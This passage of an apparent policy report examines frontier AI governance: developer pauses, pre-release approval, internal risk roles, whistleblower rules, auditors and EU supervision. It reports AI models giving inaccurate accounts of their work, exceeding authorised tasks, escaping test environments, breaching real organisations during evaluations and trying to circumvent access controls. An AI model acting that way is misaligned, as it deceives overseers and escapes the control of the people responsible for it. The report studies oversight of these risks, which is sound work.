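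OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use 11 days later, on 1 October, after tightening its network controls, and now trains frontier models without live internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's testing agents found weaknesses in almost every service that had kept a limited connection. The pause was consistent with Measure 4.2, which calls for new safeguards and a new assessment before proceeding. However, OpenAI itself decided that the new safeguards were sufficient, and it did not need a regulator's agreement to resume training.

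On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. This was not the model involved in the 20 September incident, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also exceeded its authorised tasks without asking. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

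This decision comes closest to something the law could have required. If OpenAI had found the risk of losing control of the model unacceptable, releasing it would have broken OpenAI's own framework and therefore SB 53, as well as its commitment under the Code. But OpenAI hasn't publicly said that the model failed the legal acceptance test. Its framework describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and the second tier requires a model to evade detection reliably, which goes well beyond sometimes misreporting its work. On the public evidence, the decision was therefore at least partly voluntary. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

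A developer that holds back a model also doesn't have to publish a transparency report or send the AI Office a Model Report about it. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra's problems because OpenAI talked to journalists. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to keep refining the underlying model, and this work could shape later versions.

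### Anthropic's pauses

On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured cyber evaluations.

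SB 53 has no rule about individual training environments, and the two promises to delay in Anthropic's scaling policy cover other situations. Measure 4.2 applied to Anthropic in the same limited way as to OpenAI. The pause therefore appears to have been voluntary, although ignoring such breaches would have made a company's risk management harder to defend afterwards.

Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks. The company said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

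Voluntary pauses have an obvious weakness. OpenAI said that suspending its work put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a new process in which a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company's own safety group and board committee may review those judgments. California's attorney general sued OpenAI the same month, accusing it of putting growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

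### Approval before release

Medicines law gives the final decision to a regulator rather than the manufacturer. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic after checking its flavour, appearance and smell but not whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. As *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The Food and Drug Administration then had 60 days to object. Amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days and required clinical trials to show that drugs worked.

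*Certified Safe* proposes a similar system for frontier AI, based mainly on how US regulators certify aircraft. A developer would need permission before a large training run. During training, the regulator would set the conditions for release and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after the regulator had checked the results.

The strongest argument for requiring approval before release is that it changes what happens when nobody knows whether a model is safe. Under SB 53 and the Code, a developer can release a model on its own judgment, and officials have to find a reason to intervene. Under an approval system, the developer would have to persuade someone who doesn't profit from the release. The requirement would also apply equally to competitors, so a careful company would lose less by waiting. There are few enough frontier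 models for a regulator to examine each one, and their development follows a fairly standard sequence.

The main objection is that regulators don't yet know what to demand. A drug trial can compare patients who took a medicine for a particular illness with patients who didn't, but a frontier model has no single use, and its worst effects may be too rare to observe in a trial. It may also behave differently when it detects a test. An approval based on weak evidence could give the public false confidence and give the developer an official endorsement to cite in court.

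Approval adds little protection if the regulator depends on the company for its analysis. US regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed within about two years, killing 346 people.

Approval would also be slow and expensive. Delaying a model that finds software flaws by an extra six months would leave defenders without it, while a developer in another country might release something similar. Developers change their models often, so the regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that if the rule applied only to release, a developer could still use an unapproved model internally.

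On 1 December, OpenAI's leaders proposed a limited step in this direction. According to InfoCom, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. If developers judged their own evidence, the proposal would add a common trigger to Measure 4.2 but would not amount to approval.

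Approval requirements should probably start with publishing the weights of the most capable models. If releasing a hosted model turns out to be a mistake, a regulator can order the developer to switch it off, so notice and a short waiting period may be enough. Nobody can reverse the publication of weights. EU law already requires consent before the release of a genetically modified organism for much the same reason. An approval rule wouldn't stop a developer abroad from publishing a similar model, but at least some irreversible decisions would no longer depend only on the developer's judgment.

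## Who inside the company answers for risk

Someone inside the company must decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and that person often has commercial reasons to approve it. Bank lenders and traders have a similar conflict of interest, so banks divide risk work among three groups that check one another. The EU's Code adapts this arrangement for frontier developers, while California lets each company decide how to organise the work.

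### How banks divide the work

In the three lines model, the first line is the people who take the risk. A lending manager who approves a €20 million loan has to assess its risk and remains responsible if the borrower defaults. The second line, a separate risk department under a chief risk officer, sets limits and checks the manager's assessment. The third line, internal audit, examines whether both groups did their jobs and reports to the board.

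The chief risk officer doesn't run any business that earns money by taking risks. Under Federal Reserve rules, the officer at a large US bank group reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee, which an independent director must chair. If the chief executive overrules the officer, the officer can take the dispute to the directors.

Suppose an AI company with the same structure plans to release a model on 1 June (the case is invented).

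1. *Product team.* The head of product owns the risk. Her team finds that the model's filters block 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and she proposes release.
2. *Risk department.* The chief risk officer's staff repeat some of the tests. They discover that the product team tested only in English and that the filters block just 80% of requests in Portuguese. The officer asks for a three-week delay.
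3. *Board committee.* The chief executive sides with the head of product, so the officer goes to the risk committee, which postpones the release until engineers repair the filters.
4. *Internal audit.* In September, auditors check that the repaired filters were in place before release and that the risk department had received every test result.

The auditors stay out of the decision in May so that they can review it impartially later. The head of product remains responsible throughout and can't excuse a bad release by pointing out that the risk department missed the problem too.

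*Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) recommends that AI companies adopt the model. Schuett argues that it would expose risks that nobody is managing, make existing practices more effective, and give the board information that doesn't come only from the executives it oversees. He acknowledges that there is little evidence the model works, and that it could create bureaucracy or a false sense of security.

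### Evidence from banks

The best-known evidence on risk departments is Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013). They studied about 70 large listed US bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010, and scored each company's risk department every year. The criteria included whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

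The main measure of risk was the average fall in a company's shares on the worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. Companies with higher scores before the 2008 crisis had smaller extreme falls, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next.

This doesn't prove that strong risk officers prevented losses. A cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid reckless loans. Even comparing the same bank over time can mislead, because a new chief executive could change both the pay and the lending. The study also measured losses to the banks and their shareholders, not harm to outsiders.

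The study is still useful because it measured how much standing the chief risk officer had, as well as whether there was one. Lehman Brothers had a chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, who opposed its aggressive growth. The bank moved her to a government relations job in 2007 and went bankrupt the following year.

### The Code's four roles

Commitment 8 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to assign four responsibilities. Measure 8.1 presumes that a signatory has done so properly if it follows this arrangement:

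| Responsibility | Who holds it | Nearest equivalent in a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another suitable independent body | Board risk committee |
| Ownership | Executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research | Lending manager |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run research, product development or similar work | Chief risk officer |
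| Assurance | A chief audit executive or similar, with internal audit and, as appropriate, external assurance | Internal audit |

The ban on the risk officer also running research or product applies only as a condition of the presumption. A company can still combine the jobs if it persuades the AI Office that the arrangement suits its structure. Small and mid-sized companies can qualify for the presumption without separating the jobs.

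The Code also gives the risk officer less power than US banking rules do. It doesn't guarantee direct access to the board, a veto or protection against dismissal. If the invented company's risk officer had lacked access to the board, the chief executive's decision would have stood and the model would have been released in June.

Measure 8.2 requires the company's governing bodies to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people with these responsibilities. Computing power matters because thorough tests use the same scarce chips that researchers want for training. The Code sets no minimum but requires the resources to be appropriate for the risk.

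Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture, meaning habits that let staff raise and discuss dangers openly. Its examples include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Tying a tester's bonus to an on-time launch would be a bad sign. The measure's examples describe good practice, so missing one isn't automatically a breach.

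SB 53 covers internal responsibility for risk in one item on its list of framework subjects, which reads "instituting internal governance practices" in AGORA's text. A developer could satisfy this item with a board committee and an audit department, or perhaps with one compliance manager who reports to the head of product.

### How three companies fill the roles

OpenAI's governance framework makes its US operating company responsible for complying with SB 53 and the board of OpenAI Ireland responsible for oversight under the Code. The framework doesn't explain how directors of an Irish subsidiary could stop a release that executives in California want. It also doesn't identify who fills the Code's monitoring role, although the company may have told the AI Office.

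The older Preparedness Framework describes release decisions more clearly. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI also has a Head of Preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, whom it hired from Anthropic in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*.

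In July, OpenAI put its safety department under Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the move would give safety engineers a say in model development much earlier. His argument is reasonable, but a department that answers to a research executive would not meet the Code's test for independent monitoring. To rely on the presumption, OpenAI would need someone else to do that monitoring. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

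OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally requested two delays and met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. On other occasions, the committee's requests for more data also held up a model. These delays are better evidence of real oversight than an organisation chart, although the public doesn't know which models were delayed or why.

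Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has enough support. The committee's members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence of dedicated staff to help them. The group also points to the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee, which couldn't have overruled that decision without hearing about it.

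The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the committee on 9 September. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to run its voluntary policy, and in October 2024 gave it to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He understood the models very well but was not independent of the research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust provides some independent oversight, since its members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of its directors. The temptation to follow careless competitors is strongest when a company's model would add little to the risk that already exists. If Anthropic proceeds partly for that reason, both the board and the Trust must approve,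 as GovAI explains.

Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* assigns review of the company's response plans to internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council. The company has said that Shane Legg, its co-founder and chief AGI scientist, leads that council. Its parent, Alphabet, has an audit committee of independent directors, but the framework describes the councils' work in much more detail than any role for the board.

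### Personal accountability

Financial law can also hold individual executives responsible. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of each listed US company to certify its financial reports. They must confirm that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the legal requirements faces up to 20 years in prison.

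Convictions can be hard to obtain. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. But the duty also helps prevent problems, because executives who have to sign a report have good reason to question the people who wrote it.

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, each senior banker has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that person's area, regulators can penalise the person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Regulators must also approve people for the most important jobs, including chief risk officer and head of internal audit, before they start.

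TSB's computer migration in 2018 resembles a bad AI release. The bank moved its customers to a new system before the system was ready, and many could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, fined the former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not made sure the bank had enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. The regulator did not have to prove that he intended harm.

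The AI Act and SB 53 both direct their penalties at the company, and neither requires an executive to certify a framework or a risk assessment. Ordinary fraud or company law might still apply to an executive who lies, but not to one who failed to ask whether a model's filters worked in Portuguese. A fair rule on executives' liability for AI would penalise them only for failing to take reasonable steps, because even a careful executive could misjudge a new model.

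### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking other systems
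- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and has problems fixed
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors

The accord's arrangement resembles the three lines model, and its promise of an independent board committee is more specific than anything in SB 53's governance provision. But the accord doesn't require the internal team to be separate from research or product. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

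The accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). No authority can fine a company for breaking it, although its text says it might make sense to turn the steps into law. Still, if a developer falsely claimed to have set up the committee, California could argue that it had made a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to make sure their voluntary commitments match what they tell regulators and state attorneys general.

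### Protection for whistleblowers

Whistleblower law helps when the internal structure fails. In 2024, OpenAI released former employees from agreements that could have cost them their vested shares if they criticised the company. SB 53 now prohibits frontier developers from using contracts to prevent protected reports and from retaliating against staff who make them.

The main protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or over the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the statute or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing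 evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

SB 53 also requires large developers to have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the whistleblower every month and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This may be the law's most practical governance rule, because the board can learn of problems without relying on the chief executive to report them. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations of its scaling policy, an emergency alert system, and a general forum for safety concerns.

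According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the protection, so an outside tester may have to rely on other law. A product engineer who discovers a danger may not be covered either. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but a developer that sets its own risk limits can create serious danger without breaking the law.

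The EU protects more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive covers contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act or the public is in imminent danger. However, it mainly concerns breaches of law, and an engineer in San Francisco might struggle to rely on it. The Code lists non-retaliation against people who disclose systemic risks as a sign of a healthy culture, but this doesn't give a dismissed engineer a right to sue.

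### Where the bank model fits badly

A bank can hire a risk officer who has spent twenty years judging loans at other banks. Few people can judge whether a new frontier model is hiding its abilities, and many of those who can also build such models. If a developer moves them into a separate risk department, they may lose touch with the research and miss problems they would otherwise have noticed. If they stay on the research team, their pay and promotion depend on the person whose project they might delay.

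A partial solution is to have testers work alongside researchers, with the risk officer deciding the testers' pay and the board committee approving their dismissal. Internal audit is easier to transfer, because an auditor who could not design a promised test can still check whether staff ran it and reported the result.

No regulator vets the people in these jobs. British officials can reject a bank's candidate for chief risk officer, but neither the AI Office nor California has that power over a developer's choice. A company can therefore appoint someone who lacks the knowledge or the will to object. Vetting would be difficult while the profession is so new, but regulators could at least require developers to name the officer publicly and explain any dismissal.

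## Outside auditors, evaluators and supervisors

A developer's risk officer and internal auditors work for the developer, so the law also gives outsiders a role. Evaluators test the model, and outside auditors check whether the developer followed the law and its own framework. Supervisors are public authorities that can compel the developer to hand over information.

Evaluators, auditors and supervisors would approach the same problem differently. At the invented company whose filters worked much better in English than in Portuguese, an evaluator could find the weakness by sending requests in Portuguese. An auditor might discover that the company's framework promised tests in every supported language and that nobody had run them. A supervisor that received complaints from Lisbon could demand the test records.

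### Laboratories, accountants and bank examiners

William Merrill, an American electrical engineer, started what became Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical goods for fire risk. Fire insurers paid for the early work and wanted accurate results because they also paid claims for fire damage. Today the manufacturer usually pays a laboratory to test its product.

Financial auditors sample a company's records, check its controls and give an opinion on its accounts. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on the new US audit laws, expects AI auditors to work the same way, with their reputations at stake. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's false accounts. But the fear of ruin didn't stop Andersen from approving them. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $52 million, roughly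 half of it for consulting.

Bank examiners have much more power. At the largest US national banks, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work on site all year. They can examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice.

One kind of outside check can't replace another, as the case of the French company PIP shows. PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, which certified PIP's quality system for the European market, reviewed documents and visited by appointment but did not test the implants. PIP hid the evidence before each visit. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

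### Outside tests under the Code

Appendix 3.5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a signatory to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and secure systems for handling what they learn. The signatory must give them adequate access, information and time. It must not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission, because it could use them to train its next model to pass the same tests.

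A signatory can skip the outside tests if its model is at least as safe as a reference model. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score no higher on quick benchmarks, and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. A new flagship model will rarely qualify because it will normally score higher. The reference can be a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025, even if no outsider tested it. The signatory must know that model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

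The Code also excuses a signatory that searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer could deter evaluators by offering a low fee or very restrictive terms, so the AI Office should look at the terms of the call as well as its result.

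ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. The Act's text is less clear, because Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but doesn't mention outsiders, and recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing". A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, could therefore argue that its own testers are enough.

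### A yearly audit in Illinois

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the state's Act. That section covers the safety framework, transparency reports, misleading statements and summaries of internal risk. According to the Illinois General Assembly's final text, the auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result.

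The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can forbid notes or copies. The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including the authority of the senior staff responsible for them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

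The audit mostly measures the developer against its own framework, so a developer that promised very little can pass easily. The audit's stated scope does not include the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is in Section 15.

Illinois officials are also entitled only to the redacted report. The Act's secrecy rules allow for the possibility that officials hold an unredacted version, but nothing in the audit section requires the developer to supply one. The redactions might therefore prevent an official from reading the most important passage.

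Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law instead of compliance with its own Act, but only if the federal law requires equivalent independent audits.

### California's register of auditors

California approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. MLex (2026), a legal news service, links them to policymakers' growing reluctance to let AI companies assess their own safety. The laws set standards for auditors but don't require any frontier developer to hire one.

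SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It must also develop procedures for suspending an auditor, for example over conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. The law allows the company under assessment to pay the auditor at market rates.

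AB 1405 creates a public state register of auditors. From 2029, only those on it may sell audits of the AI controls that a company needs to comply with state law. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not review their own work or negotiate a job with the client during the audit. Anyone who had material responsibility at the client for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. The audit report must list anything within its scope that the auditor could not examine, so that readers don't mistake an incomplete audit for a clean one.

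California is setting up a register of auditors before it requires much auditing. Illinois's mandatory audits begin a year before that register opens, and its audit rules don't require auditors to register. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system, according to the Transparency Coalition.

### Summaries of internal risk

Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are closer to the regular reports a bank files with its supervisor than to an audit, because the company writes them and no outsider has to check them.

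A company might report in its summary that 2,000 employees use an unreleased model to write software, that the model tried to get around its access controls in 3 of 10,000 test runs, and that the company considers the risk low. An official would want to know how the testers chose the runs and what the model did in the three bad ones. SB 53 doesn't give the office a specific power to demand the full assessment, although the Attorney General can use general investigative powers.

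Illinois requires similar summaries, lets only officials who need the information read them, and exempts them from freedom-of-information requests. This secrecy is reasonable because a description of a model's weaknesses could help a thief or a competitor, but it leaves a few officials as the only outside readers. The Carnegie report that Ziosi co-wrote concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating frontier AI.

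### The Gujarat trial

The Code, Illinois and California all let the developer choose and pay the outsider who checks it. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effects of having someone else do both.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, and 473 factories. Heavily polluting factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their smoke and waste water. The rules already set qualifications for auditors and limited how many years in a row one could audit the same factory.

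The researchers left 240 factories under this system. For the other 233, they made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of factories and repeated the readings, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the solid particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. With the changes in place, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it wasn't.

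The factories' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the normal spread between factories. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk of action by the regulator.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that incentives, rather than a lack of skill, caused most of the false readings. But the researchers made several changes at once, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

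### Who should choose an AI auditor

Illinois's ban on payment by results doesn't remove an auditor's main incentive to please the client, which is the prospect of being rehired. Auditors in Gujarat had a reason to report false readings even without a contract that rewarded them, because the factory they audited would choose the next year's auditor. The pressure on an AI auditor could be stronger, since losing one of three possible clients would cost it a large part of its income.

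Illinois could adopt most of the Gujarat remedy. It already charges large developers a fee when they file their disclosure statements. The state could collect the cost of the audit in the same way, assign an auditor from an approved list, and let the developer object only over a real conflict of interest.

Back-checks would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat because there are so few developers. Suppose an auditor falsifies every report and the regulator rechecks each one with a probability of one in five. The chance of catching the auditor at least once is

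after 10 audits: 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

after 3 audits: 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

To reach 89% with only three audits, the regulator would have to recheck just over half of them.

Smoke is also easier to remeasure than the quality of a company's controls. A second auditor of an AI developer could confirm that staff ran a promised test on the right version of a model, but might reasonably disagree with the first about whether the controls were adequate. The trial is therefore better evidence about how to appoint auditors for AI developers than about how much their work would reduce risk.

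### The EU AI Office's first requests

A supervisor doesn't depend on the developer to hire or rehire it. The AI Office has been able to use its enforcement powers against model developers since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the requests as the EU's first step to enforce the AI Act against AI developers.

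One set of questions covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, according to the legal-news site Mondaq. Signatories of the Code should already have answered much of the first set in their Model Reports. The AI Office may have asked because it found gaps in those reports, or because it wanted the same information from companies that hadn't signed.

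The requests to model developers were titled "Simple request for information", but they are binding, and a company can be fined for ignoring one or giving false answers. In EU competition law, by contrast, companies don't have to answer a simple request, and Mondaq describes a similar rule for requests about certain AI systems.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. It quoted Virkkunen as saying that competition could push companies to release products they hadn't tested enough.

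On 6 November, the AI Office sent both companies more specific questions about their agents' escapes from test environments, including how many had happened and which had affected Europe. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say formal proceedings may follow in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument would test how far the Act applies, because it largely excludes research done before a model reaches the market.

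Agence Europe reported that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety when Virkkunen answered a question about its capacity earlier in 2026. The office can also draw on the EU's cybersecurity agency, a lead scientific adviser and a Scientific Panel of independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The panel can formally alert the office to a systemic risk, and whistleblowers and businesses that build on a model have their own reporting channels, which gives the office information that doesn't depend on the developer's account.

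The AI Office also lacks some of a bank examiner's powers. According to Mondaq, it can inspect premises and interview staff for certain AI systems, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. For the underlying models, Mondaq lists information requests and evaluations. So the AI Office can test a model but may not be able to question the engineers who decided to keep training it.

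### New York's DIGIT

New York's AI supervisor is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which oversees banks and insurers. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) will implement the RAISE Act. Large frontier developers must register through DIGIT's portal by 1 January 2027, The Paypers reports.

It makes sense to place DIGIT in the department. Since 2017 the department has required financial companies to run a cybersecurity programme and file a yearly statement on their compliance, so its staff have experience of judging how companies manage technical risks. But being in the same department as bank examiners does not give DIGIT their powers. Those powers come from banking law, and examiners can enforce them partly because a bank needs a licence.

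DIGIT will get technical help from the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review companies' safety frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital, so it has funding other than fees from the developers it evaluates. It should publish its donors' names, because money from an AI company or its investors would create a conflict of interest similar to the one fees create.

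### When the regulator relies on the company's engineers

A supervisor without enough experts may ask the company's own staff to do the checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long done this. Under its delegation programme, Boeing employees reviewed parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and managed them.

The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down if a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail's control surface about four times as far. Some FAA officials did not learn of the change or understand how much it mattered. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight that crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed in March 2019.

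In a 2016 Boeing survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of respondents who did this delegated work said they had perceived undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

Defenders of delegation usually argue that a regulator can't hire enough specialists to do everything itself. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individuals who do the delegated work, and prohibited manufacturers from interfering with them.

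Frontier developers have even more freedom than Boeing, which needed the FAA to certify its aircraft. The history of MCAS also suggests that if a developer gives a model new tools or more independence after an evaluation, its engineers should tell the evaluators directly, and the evaluators should be able to reopen their assessment.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedding outside evaluators at the company. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The authority of embedded evaluators has a very different basis from that of resident bank examiners, though the two roles might look similar.

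| | Resident bank examiner | Embedded evaluator under a voluntary pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right to the bank's records and officers | Whatever the company agrees to |
| Independence | Works for a public agency | Depends on who chooses, pays and can replace the evaluator |
| Power to act | The agency can order changes | No legal power to order changes |

Embedding evaluators still has a clear advantage over testing shortly before release, because an evaluator who is present during training could see how staff use a model internally and respond to warnings. During OpenAI's incident on 20 September, for example, an embedded evaluator might have noticed that the run was still going long after the alarm. But without the authority to stop the run, the evaluator could only have urged OpenAI's staff to do so.

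Evidence from banks suggests that close supervision can reduce risk. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which receive more attention from supervisors, with similar banks elsewhere. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loan portfolios and did not grow more slowly.

Having examiners present isn't enough, though. In January 2010, examiners at Wells Fargo learned that the bank had recorded about 700 whistleblower complaints about its sales practices. According to their agency's own review, they did not investigate the cause. Employees continued to open accounts without customers' permission, and the agency didn't fine the bank until 2016.

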